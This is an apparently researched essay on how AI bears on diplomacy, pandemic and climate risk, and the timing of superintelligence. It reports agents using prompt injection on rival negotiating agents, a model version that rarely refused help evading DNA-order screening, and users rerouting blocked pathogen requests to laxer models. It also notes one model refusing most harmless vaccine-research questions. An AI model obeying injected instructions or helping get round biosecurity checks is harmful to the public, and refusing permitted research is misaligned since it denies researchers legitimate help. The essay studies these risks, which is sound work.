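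This is good evidence that AI can help strangers write a fair summary of their differences, but weaker evidence about diplomacy. The human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals, and nobody had to carry out what the group agreed. The method also relied on honest opinions. A diplomat who knew how it worked might exaggerate every objection to move the next draft towards his government's position. A well-written text also cannot settle a dispute between two governments that already understand each other but both want, for example, the same island.

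Vaccaro and colleagues later held a competition, reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), in which people from around the world wrote instructions for AI agents that then negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times. Warm agents generally did better, as warm people often do, while dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share. Some competitors had their agents use prompt injection, sending messages that trick another model into following new instructions. A foreign ministry that used an agent would have to worry that an opponent could get the agent to reveal the worst deal the ministry would accept.

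Some of the better-known uses of AI by governments and the UN are more modest. In 2020, UN mediators in Yemen and Libya used software from Remesh to consult hundreds of people online at once, with AI grouping their answers so that mediators could see where they agreed. This let the mediators hear from people who would never have been included in the talks, though it could not make the armed factions listen to them. In 2024, the US State Department introduced an internal chatbot, StateChat, to help staff translate, summarise and draft. Such tools may save a lot of time, but governments rarely fail to agree because drafting takes too long.

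The tests therefore support giving diplomats AI to organise opinions, suggest wording and search large amounts of monitoring data, with people checking the results. They do not show that AI can bring hostile governments to an agreement they would otherwise refuse. Researchers could test this by simulating treaty negotiations in which only some teams of experienced diplomats have AI help, then comparing the deals the teams reach and how well those deals hold up when one side has a chance to cheat. Jia and Wang are enthusiastic about using AI to spot risks and prepare early designs for rules, but they would leave coordination between countries to humans because it is inherently political.

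### Making promises believable

Many agreements fail because one side expects the other to break its word later. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might let countries make binding commitments. For example, a rich country could put money under the control of an AI system that both sides had inspected, and the system would pay a poorer country as soon as that country reported a dangerous outbreak. The poorer country would then have less reason to hide the outbreak to protect its trade.

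An automatic promise works only if its conditions are well chosen. The World Bank's pandemic bonds, which did not use AI, were meant to pay out once an outbreak passed set limits. They paid nothing for the large Ebola epidemic that began in Congo in 2018, because too few people had died in a second country, and they paid for COVID-19 only in April 2020. AI might judge an outbreak more sensibly than a fixed formula does. But the more judgement a system uses, the harder it is for either side to predict what it will do, and the purpose of an automatic promise is to be predictable.

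A government that owns the computers can switch them off, so it would have to give up that power to make the promise binding. It would then be unable to stop the system if it made a mistake. Rendall and colleagues also note that binding commitments would create new opportunities for coercion. A state could bind itself to carry out threats as well as promises, and automated nuclear retaliation appeals to some governments for the same reason.

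### Forgeries, unequal tools and distrust

AI also gives outsiders new ways to interfere in diplomacy. In the summer of 2025, someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, and contacted three foreign ministers. The attempt failed, but a better one during a crisis might succeed. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI could enable large-scale deception and propaganda, including by third parties who want two other countries to misjudge each other. Jia and Wang are more concerned that AI-made propaganda will gradually degrade public debate and deepen mistrust. A leader who wants to sign an agreement then has to persuade people who believe the other country is lying. Secure, direct channels between governments let an official call back and check whether a message is real, but they don't reduce this public mistrust.

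Countries will also have very different tools. Large delegations at climate or health talks can send specialists to every meeting, while a small country's few delegates have to choose which to attend. AI could narrow that gap by reading every draft overnight and explaining what had changed, or widen it if the richest countries keep the best systems for themselves. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had language models bargain with each other over consumer goods and found that some got significantly better deals for their users than others. Treaty talks are different from consumer sales, but a small country would still be right to ask whose model it was using. If the model ran on a rival's computers, the rival might be able to read the country's negotiating position. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, as well as Jia and Wang, want the leading countries to help others build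 up their own abilities, though the leading countries would then be strengthening countries they will later bargain against.

Distrust of AI-produced evidence may be the hardest of these problems for arms control. Suppose the United States uses AI to analyze thousands of satellite images and concludes that China is hiding missiles. China could reply that the images are fake or the AI is biased, and other countries might have no way to tell whether that is true. As forgeries become more convincing, true accusations become easier to dismiss. A government might also keep its best evidence secret to avoid revealing how its satellites work.

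The test-ban network offers a partial answer. It sends its raw data to all member states, which can analyse it with their own software and decide for themselves whether somebody has tested a bomb. A treaty that relied on AI could work the same way, with shared sensors and separate models. A country would find it hard to keep denying a violation that all the models had detected, and if the models disagreed, the dispute would at least be about a particular place, where the treaty could require an inspection.

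## Does AI make pandemics and climate change easier or harder to manage?

Pandemics and climate change are technical problems as well as diplomatic ones, and AI is already changing the technical work. A model that helps scientists design vaccines might also help someone make a pathogen. AI affects the climate mainly through the electricity that data centres use and the energy it could save elsewhere.

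### Who could make a pathogen

Someone who wants to cause an epidemic needs knowledge, equipment and practical skill. Much of the knowledge is in print, but a beginner may not know which parts matter or why an experiment has failed. Practical skill is harder to acquire, because people usually learn it by working beside someone who has it. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had also tried to make biological weapons but failed, despite having plenty of money and members with scientific training.

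*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could lower these barriers. A general language model can explain, plan and troubleshoot, which might let more people do what experts already can. Specialised design tools, trained on genetic or protein data, might let experts make something that doesn't exist in nature. The paper found that research on both dangers was immature and often speculative.

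Design tools have improved quickly since then. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in March 2025 that no existing AI tool could design a new virus. That September, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported making working viruses from genomes generated by an AI model. These viruses infect only bacteria, and the scientists started from a well-known natural one, so the task was much easier than designing a human pathogen. The scientists hope such viruses will cure infections that no longer respond to antibiotics.

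### Trials with beginners

Beginners seem to gain far more from AI at a computer than at a laboratory bench. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered difficult biology questions and wrote code for biological problems. Those with language models were right over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those without, or about four times the odds. They did no better than those without on long written answers about virology.

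*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help for novices in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks on tasks like those needed to make a virus. They worked with a harmless virus, and nobody taught them the techniques. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading language models with the safety filters switched off.

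Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. With so few successes, AI could have cut the success rate to a quarter or raised it to 2.6 times what it was without AI. Hong and colleagues combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, though again it might have had no effect. People with AI did get further, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. But the models often recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

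The trial is good evidence that models with high test scores in mid-2025 did not enable beginners to do a virologist's work. It is weaker evidence about today's models, which are more capable, and it did not include trained biologists, who already have many more of the necessary skills. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it described a test in which biologists with doctorates wrote better plans for an imaginary biological catastrophe with the model than with the internet alone, although no plan was fully workable. No public trial seems to have measured how much AI helps experts with laboratory work.

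### What experts expect

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reported the largest survey of experts on this question. The institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity specialists and 22 leading general forecasters to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change if AI passed certain tests or if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards.

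| What the experts assumed | Median estimate of the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The survey in effect measured AI as a risk factor, because the experts estimated the chance of the same event under different assumptions about AI. They didn't have to decide whether such an epidemic would be an AI disaster or a biological one. By their estimates, AI that could match the virologists would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk. If the risk then stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 14%, compared with 3% at the original rate.

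The difference is only a rough measure of how much risk AI itself would add. The 0.3% estimate already allows for some AI progress by 2028. Experts told that AI had matched the virologists might also raise their estimates because they infer that technology in general is moving faster than expected. The estimates also seem inconsistent, because the experts gave a lower risk to AI letting half of all non-experts make influenza than to AI getting a high test score, though the first sounds much more dangerous.

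The forecasts about safeguards come closer to estimating cause and effect, because people could choose to adopt the safeguards. AI companies would make their models harder to trick into giving dangerous help, and the law would require suppliers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The median expert thought these measures together would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 points that AI had added. In the institute's fuller description, companies would also have to stop publishing the weights of the most advanced models. Anyone who has these files can run the model on their own computers and remove its protections. Some companies already publish the weights of capable models, so governments could not achieve this reduction by regulating only a few American firms.

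Most of the experts thought AI wouldn't pass the virology test until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the top team in April 2025.

The yearly risk is not necessarily 1.5% now. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. Their question covered a slightly broader event, including outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, and the median estimate was still 0.3%. These were different people, and some may not have known about o3's score, but they evidently had not concluded from it that the risk was five times higher.

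Parry and colleagues also asked these people to predict the results of the laboratory trial. The median forecaster expected 27% of the people with AI to complete the core tasks, about five times the real figure. Superforecasters came closest, and virologists did worst. After learning the results, 26 people lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak, 9 raised them and 30 left them unchanged. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

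A new trial could push the estimates back up. If 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the others did, the median forecaster would put the yearly risk at 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded, the estimate would be 1.3%. The forecasters predicted that only 7% of people with AI would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 one. Earlier forecasters badly misjudged the speed of AI progress, so repeating the trial with current models would be more informative than another survey.

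None of these figures is an estimate of extinction risk. A beginner who copied a known virus might well cause an epidemic that killed 100,000 people. COVID-19 killed at least seven million, and a tenth of humanity is more than 800 million. Disasters on those larger scales would probably require a pathogen unlike any people have encountered before, and therefore much more skill.

### The newest models

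The latest models do very well on written tests of virology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest flagship model scored about 61% on a virology test, compared with 21.6% for human experts. The model scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on that test but lower than GPT-6 Astra on two other biology tests, and SecureBio saw no sudden jump in ability. Britain's AI Security Institute had already reported in 2025 that models could outperform experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work.

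SecureBio's most important finding was that an early version of the model, with OpenAI's separate filters turned off, refused only 2% of requests to help get past the checks that DNA suppliers make. Earlier models had refused all of them. The outside testing found this weakness in time for OpenAI to fix it, and the corrected version refused every request. Versions with all their protections on never gave this help, even before the fix.

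Safeguards can also change after release. For its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), SecureBio regularly put 542 questions, some hazardous and some harmless, to models from ten developers. Most models behaved consistently over a month, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless questions to 57%. Before that change, a vaccine researcher asking it a harmless question would have got no answer more often than not.

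OpenAI has also started testing skills closer to real research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test in which a model has to predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments. A researcher could use a model that did this well to skip experiments likely to fail. That would help both people developing cures and people developing weapons, so a high score wouldn't show which group would gain more.

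Evidence from actual use suggests that the concern is more about AI helping trained scientists than about it helping beginners. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stronger protections as a precaution. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported that its 2025 models had tested well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled person with dangerous research. The company can no longer give that assurance about its current models.

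The company also described five cases of research that might support either medicine or weapons. All involved working scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer its services, and the company did not claim that any of them meant harm. In one case, its filters blocked a request for help with a plan to make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The platform that relayed the request was back within days of being banned, and its developer then sent such requests to less restrictive models. In another case, a reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to write, in about an hour, a complete grant application about the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filters allowed it because the research aimed to weaken a virus.

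These cases show that some state-linked researchers want this help and will go to some trouble to get it. They don't show that anyone has built a weapon, or how much faster the research went. Anthropic judged that its weakest models had given a bird flu researcher mostly clerical help. But a filter can't detect a scientist's intentions, and the company concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to users it had vetted. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that developers have tested vetted access less consistently than ordinary public use. Developers also use different methods and baselines, which makes it hard for a regulator to tell whose model is more dangerous.

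### Can defence keep up?

AI could help most at the start of an outbreak. If cases double every week, an outbreak found four weeks earlier has a sixteenth as many cases. Software can search hospital records, news reports and genetic material in sewage for unusual patterns. On 31 December 2019, a program from the Canadian company BlueDot flagged strange cases of pneumonia in Wuhan. But ProMED, an email network run by human experts, had sent a warning the day before, and most governments did little for weeks after both warnings.

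AI can also help scientists prepare for new variants of a virus. Thadani, Gurev and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from prepandemic data to forecast viral escape*, trained a model only on data from before 2020. Its predictions of which mutations would help the COVID-19 virus escape immunity were about as accurate as those from large laboratory experiments. Vaccine makers could use such predictions to choose designs that would stay effective longer.

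Designing vaccines faster saves little time if most of the delay comes after design. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. Trials, manufacturing and review took up almost all of those eleven months, and billions of people then had to be vaccinated. AI might shorten some of these steps, for example by choosing trial sites where infections are about to rise, but researchers would still have to wait to see which participants fall ill. Attackers don't face this delay because they don't have to prove that anything is safe.

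Prevention can move faster. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign dangerous proteins on a computer and tested whether DNA suppliers' screening software would recognise them. Some programs missed many of the new versions. After their makers updated them, the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The makers were able to catch up in this case because friendly researchers found the gap first and gave them time to close it.

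It is not clear whether AI currently helps attackers or defenders more. Defenders have far more people and money, and they can use the best models openly. They also have measures that work against almost any airborne germ, such as better ventilation and good masks, and these don't depend on having better software than an attacker. But defenders have to build and pay for them beforehand, and AI doesn't make governments more willing to do that. By contrast, an improvement in a model's biological skill can reach all of the model's users on the day it is released.

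### What data centres add to emissions

AI also harms the climate directly through the electricity that data centres use. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 update from the International Energy Agency (IEA), estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, including those that do no AI work. The world used 28,600 TWh that year, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026), so data centres used about 1.7% of the total. Based on the IEA's growth rates, they accounted for about 8% of the year's increase in demand.

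The IEA expects data centres' electricity use to roughly double to 950 TWh by 2030, or about 3% of world electricity demand. It expects their emissions to double as well, to about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. That would be about 2% of emissions from electricity generation that year, and less than 1% of the roughly 38 billion tonnes the world now emits from energy.

These projections are uncertain because AI is using less energy for a given task while people are giving it much harder work. The energy needed for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer, so a shift to those uses can cancel out a few years of efficiency gains.

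The local effects can be much larger than the global share suggests. A cluster of data centres may need new power stations and lines, which can raise other customers' bills. Some American developers plan to burn natural gas on site rather than wait for a grid connection. The IEA thinks that 15 to 27 gigawatts of these on-site gas plants may supply data centres by 2030, and that to make the supply reliable, developers will have to build 30% to 70% more capacity than they need.

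### What AI could save

AI can also reduce emissions elsewhere. It can forecast wind and sunshine so that grid operators keep fewer gas plants on standby, find faults before equipment fails, and adjust a factory's machines to use less heat. The IEA's *AI and climate change*, part of a 2025 report, estimated that wide adoption by industry of existing uses like these could cut emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035. It left out any new inventions that AI might produce, and warned that nothing yet guaranteed this adoption.

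Nicholas Stern, a British economist known for his 2006 review of the costs of climate change, and his colleagues are more optimistic. In *Green and intelligent* (2025), they estimated that AI could cut yearly emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes by 2035 in electricity, meat and dairy, and cars alone. About 1.8 billion tonnes would come from electricity, mostly because solar and wind power would work better. Food accounts for 0.9 to 3 billion tonnes and for nearly all of the uncertainty. The higher figure assumes that AI helps make meat and dairy substitutes good and cheap enough for very large numbers of people to switch to them.

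These estimates depend most on how widely industries adopt AI. If industries achieved a quarter of the IEA's 1.4 billion tonnes of savings, that would only offset the 350 million tonnes that data centres are expected to emit. On Stern and colleagues' lower estimate of savings, about a ninth would be enough. But they put the extra emissions from AI and data centres at up to 1.6 billion tonnes, and offsetting that would take half of their lower estimate. AI would probably offset the lower emissions figure and might offset the higher one, but data centres are already producing emissions, while most of the savings are still a forecast.

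Faster economic growth from AI could also offset much of the energy that AI saves. The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption. It also estimates that if AI makes economies grow faster, the world's energy demand could be 1% to 4% higher that year than otherwise. Whether the extra demand raises emissions depends on how countries generate their power. The IEA expects energy policy and technology to affect demand much more than AI-driven growth does.

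AI can also lower the cost of fossil fuels. The same software that finds good sites for wind farms can help find oil, and a factory that saves energy may lower its prices and sell more. The IEA's 1.4 billion tonnes and Stern and colleagues' range mainly cover uses of AI that reduce emissions, so neither is a forecast of AI's total effect on the climate.

### Why a better design doesn't build a power line

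An AI model might plan the best route for a power line in an afternoon. The company building the line would still have to get permission from regulators, buy land from people who may not want to sell, wait for transformers, and find investors who expected to make money over thirty or forty years. If the line crossed a border, two governments would have to agree on who paid. AI could help prepare the applications, but submitting them faster can also make the queue longer. The IEA reports that planners and regulators are already struggling with the number of requests from data centres.

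Energy companies are also slow to use the AI they already have. In an IEA survey, they named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier. Data is another problem, since rules requiring open electricity data cover only a tenth of the world's consumption. Much equipment, including some boilers, has no digital connection, so software can't adjust it.

Better forecasts do even less to settle political disagreements. Climate models from the 1970s onwards predicted later warming fairly accurately, but emissions kept rising. Governments mostly knew what would happen, but each had a reason to let others pay for preventing it. Suppose a country could spend $10 billion on cutting its emissions and prevent $50 billion of damage worldwide, including $5 billion at home. It would lose $5 billion by acting alone, and a more precise forecast of the damage wouldn't change that.

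If AI helped lower the price of the same cut from 10 to 4, the country would gain by acting even if nobody else did, and it would no longer need a treaty. This is how AI might help most with the politics of climate change. Something similar has already happened with solar panels, which many countries now buy because they are cheap. But in the invented example, a fall from 10 to only 7 would save money and still leave the country waiting for an agreement.

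Other events can affect climate change more than anything AI does. In December 2026, *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification* (Evans, 2026) reported on the agency's latest *World Energy Outlook*. The crisis in the Strait of Hormuz caused the shock and made imported oil and gas look much riskier. This gave governments and drivers a reason to switch to electricity that AI systems had not given them.

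### Two different kinds of effect

AI can help someone create a new biological hazard by making a pathogen they could not have made without it, and the pathogen can spread before anyone knows who made it. AI doesn't create a new kind of climate hazard in this way. It changes how much energy people use, what cleaner technology costs and how fast industries can adopt it, all of which were already changing for other reasons.

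AI could also raise pandemic risk much more than it worsens climate change. The experts in the 2025 survey thought that more capable AI might multiply the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic by five. Even if they were wrong by a factor of two, no plausible level of data-centre emissions would have a comparable effect on the climate. A released virus can't be recalled, but governments have more time to correct mistakes in energy policy. If data centres use too much gas, for example, a government can tax the gas or require cleaner power.

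Rules for AI matter more for pandemics than for climate change. Restricting who can use a model's biological capabilities may directly prevent an epidemic, but only if other developers adopt the same restrictions. For the climate, a carbon price or faster permitting would do more than most AI rules, and would apply to steelworks as well as data centres. Vaccines would still need factories and power lines would still need land, even with the future superintelligence that some hope would make both problems easy.

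## Would safe advanced AI solve the other problems, and is that a reason to hurry?

AI that is far more capable than people and reliably does what they want might help prevent nuclear wars, stop epidemics and cut emissions. Some people see this as a reason to build it quickly, because the world stays exposed to those dangers until it arrives. Whether they are right depends mainly on whether waiting would reduce the risk from AI by more than it adds to the risk from the other dangers.

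### Which technology should come first

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that it would be better to face superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, which would let people build machines atom by atom. A safe superintelligence could help people manage nanotechnology, but if nanotechnology came first, people who survived it would still face the danger from superintelligence. Bostrom also expected a safe superintelligence to nearly eliminate natural risks such as asteroids, and to make fewer dangerous mistakes than people do.

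An invented example shows how much the order in which technologies arrive could matter. Suppose a new weapons technology and superintelligence each carry a 10% chance of ruining humanity's prospects when they arrive. If the weapon comes first, humanity has to survive both dangers, and the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If superintelligence comes first, and a safe one would remove the danger from the weapon, humanity has to survive only the arrival of superintelligence, and the chance is 90%. But if rushing to get superintelligence first raised its risk from 10% to 19%, the advantage would disappear.

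Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same comparison with nanotechnology in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He thought that success with "Friendly AI", his name for AI with goals that are good for people, should help with nearly any other problem. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), gave ending disease and averting nuclear risk as examples. But Yudkowsky wanted faster work on making AI friendly, not faster AI in general. He considered more powerful computers a step backwards because they make it easier to build an AI but no easier to build a friendly one. He also thought that a small group can speed up a technology it likes, but that slowing one down takes a large majority and stopping one takes nearly everybody.

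Yudkowsky now wants governments to ban developing advanced AI. Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a long delay in which genetically engineered geniuses might work out how to do it safely. In 2008 Yudkowsky had decided not to rely on enhanced humans because he expected them to come too late. He can accept that a safe superintelligence would solve most other problems and still oppose hurrying, because he thinks the first one built would almost certainly be unsafe.

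Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks helps explain when waiting increases risk. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. An asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, and nuclear arsenals are dangerous every year that they exist. People face a step risk only once, during a change such as the arrival of superintelligence. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* concludes that people have a reason to end a state risk as soon as possible, but no general reason to hurry or postpone a transition. AI doesn't fit the distinction perfectly, because if people kept building superintelligent systems after the first one, each might go wrong, and some of the danger would accumulate like a state risk.

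In 2014 Bostrom thought the risks of staying in a world without superintelligence were low compared with the risk of the transition to it, so he did not welcome faster progress in computer hardware. *Superintelligence 27*, from an online reading group on his book, raises the "Great Filter" as a reason to doubt that comparison. Astronomers see no sign of other civilisations, so something may usually stop life from spreading through space. If that obstacle lies in humanity's future and is not AI, the world without superintelligence is more dangerous than it looks. But the obstacle may equally lie in the past, for example if life hardly ever begins, so this is weak evidence for hurrying.

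### What a year's delay has to achieve

Let b be the chance that other causes ruin humanity's prospects in a given year, and p the chance that the arrival of superintelligence does. If people build it now, they come through with probability 1 − p. If they wait a year and safety work lowers p by d in the meantime, they have to survive the year and then the transition. Their chance is

(1 − b)(1 − p + d).

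Waiting is better if this is larger than 1 − p, which is true when d is more than b(1 − p)/(1 − b). Since b is very small, the condition is almost exactly

d > b(1 − p).

By Toby Ord's estimates, p is 10% and the other dangers add about 7 percentage points over a century, which makes b about 0.07%. Waiting a year then improves humanity's chances if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.06 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.9%.

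The superforecasters of 2022 gave much lower figures for both kinds of extinction risk. They put b at about 0.008% and p at 0.4%, so the threshold is about 0.008 percentage points. A year of safety work would then have to remove about 2% of the risk from AI to justify the wait, compared with 0.6% on Ord's estimates. People who think AI is fairly safe therefore have somewhat more reason to hurry, but even they should wait if safety research is making reasonable progress.

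How long to wait depends on how long that progress lasts. On Ord's figures, if each year of work removes a tenth of the remaining risk from AI, people should wait about 25 years, until the risk has fallen to around 0.7%. Their overall chance of survival would rise from 90% to nearly 98%. If each year removed only a hundredth of the remaining risk, they should wait about 42 years, but their chance would rise by less than one percentage point. If each year removed only a two-hundredth, they should not wait at all.

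*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs background risk against the risk of the transition in much the same way. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care mainly about their own survival should accept even more risk, so better safety techniques might sometimes backfire by leading a selfish developer to go ahead.

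The formula assumes a safe superintelligence would end all the other dangers at once. The less it would reduce them, the weaker the reason to hurry. If it only lowered their yearly risk from b to c, a year's delay would add b − c to the risk instead of b, and the threshold would be about (b − c)(1 − p). If it removed only half of the other risk, the threshold on Ord's figures would fall from 0.06 to 0.03 points.

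The other risks may also change while people wait. If AI slightly below superintelligence made biological weapons much easier to build and raised b to 1%, a year's delay would have to lower p by 0.9 points to break even. That would be a strong reason not to stay at that stage for long, though governments could also restrict the AI causing the added risk.

Waiting might not lower p either. Bostrom lists ways a pause could go wrong. Research might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. If computers kept improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively afterwards, before people had any experience with the systems in between. Enforcing the pause could also require a powerful control apparatus that might itself become dangerous. These are objections to badly designed pauses, and they would matter less if governments could agree to limit computing power and check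 each other's compliance.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. If that meant a ten-year delay, the other dangers would have about a 0.7% chance of ruining humanity during the delay, by Ord's figures. Waiting would still improve humanity's chances if it lowered the risk from AI from 10% to below about 9.4%. But at today's global death rate, about 620 million people would die in those ten years, and this calculation doesn't count their deaths.

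### The people who die while waiting

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom leaves out future generations and asks what would be best for everyone alive today, about 170,000 of whom die each day. He compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With a safe one, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy when

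(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. This startling result depends on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

A gamble can raise life expectancy and still be unattractive. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. He therefore adds versions of his model in which people value distant years less and AI becomes safer over time. In most of them, the best delay ranges from none to a few years, though it is longer when the initial risk is very high. If safety improves very slowly, building sooner can be better because waiting reduces the risk very little.

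His basic timing model gives everyone a constant 1 in 40 risk of dying each year. That matches an average of 40 remaining years of life, but it means that 2.5% of people die every year. The real figure is about 0.75%, because most people alive today are fairly young. The model therefore overstates the deaths during a short delay about threefold. The table applies the earlier formula to both death rates, again assuming that p starts at 10% and that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

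| What people lose by waiting | Yearly loss | Fall in p that justifies the first year | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's chance of survival | 0.07% | 0.06 points | about 25 years |
| Lives, at the real death rate | 0.75% | 0.7 points | about 3 years |
| Lives, at the rate in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 2.25 points | none |

Counting individual deaths greatly changes the best delay, even at the real death rate. But the last two rows assume that a safe superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived. Bostrom expects AI just short of superintelligence to save few lives at first, because new medicines need long trials and then time to reach most of the world. A superintelligence might face some of the same delays.

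Better medicine could also remove much of the reason to hurry. Bostrom thinks that if people became confident that a treatment would soon slow ageing by 90%, it might make sense to postpone superintelligence for as long as 50 years, since most people alive today could still expect to live to see superintelligence. More specialised AI might help find such a treatment. But old, sick and very poor people have the most to gain from an early superintelligence, so giving extra weight to the worst off generally favours developing it sooner.

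Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study that system instead of guessing from weaker models. In many of his scenarios, they should reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using the system widely. When he adds safety tests to the scenarios, the best plan is to proceed soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. This strategy works only if the developer can contain the system and is willing to act on a bad result. Stopping may be hardest at that point, because the system is most valuable then and rivals may be close behind.

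*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* appears to support speeding up AI, which Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls abhorrent in the present circumstances. A reader on the forum LessWrong complained that the paper's calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and expected people to quote it as a case for acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he would not defend the idea that only the interests of existing people matter, but that those interests may be one part of a sensible view. When he introduced the paper there, he stressed that deciding on the best timing would also require considerations he had left out. The paper is a good reason to count the deaths a delay would cause, but it can't show that humanity should hurry.

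### What a long future adds

Giving weight to future generations usually favours patience. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk, because a civilisation that might last for millions of years loses little from a decade's delay. That argument depends on the future being long, which David Thorstad doubts.

Thorstad begins *High risk, low reward* with a simple model from Ord, in which every century has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of human extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, or only four centuries' worth if r is 20%.

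Suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by fr. If it survives, it gets the value of this century and the expected value of all later ones, which together come to v/r. The action is therefore worth

fr × v/r = fv.

The value of cutting this century's extinction risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. When the risk is higher, the cut is larger, but humanity also has less future to save because it will probably die out soon anyway, and the two effects cancel out. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. That is a lot, but far less than many people claim when they say that preventing extinction matters astronomically more than reducing poverty.

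Larger claims about the value of reducing extinction risk depend on the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will fall later. If the risk is 20% in this century and the next but 0.01% per century after that, Thorstad calculates that cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 160 centuries. Under constant risk, it would be worth a tenth of a century. The dangerous period also has to be short. If it lasted 20 centuries, the same cut would be worth only three centuries, and if it lasted 50, about a tenth of a century. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for someone who faces that risk for a weekend to try very hard to survive, but someone who faces it for a year would do better to enjoy the time left.

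Thorstad is unconvinced by the usual reasons for expecting risk to fall. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, for example by acting more as one, but Thorstad calculates that perfect unity would multiply countries' concern for existential risk by at most about twenty. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that richer societies would spend more on safety, as they often do on clean air. Thorstad replies that the largest risks come from new technology rather than consumption, and that protective technology can be dangerous too. For example, a system for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push one towards it.

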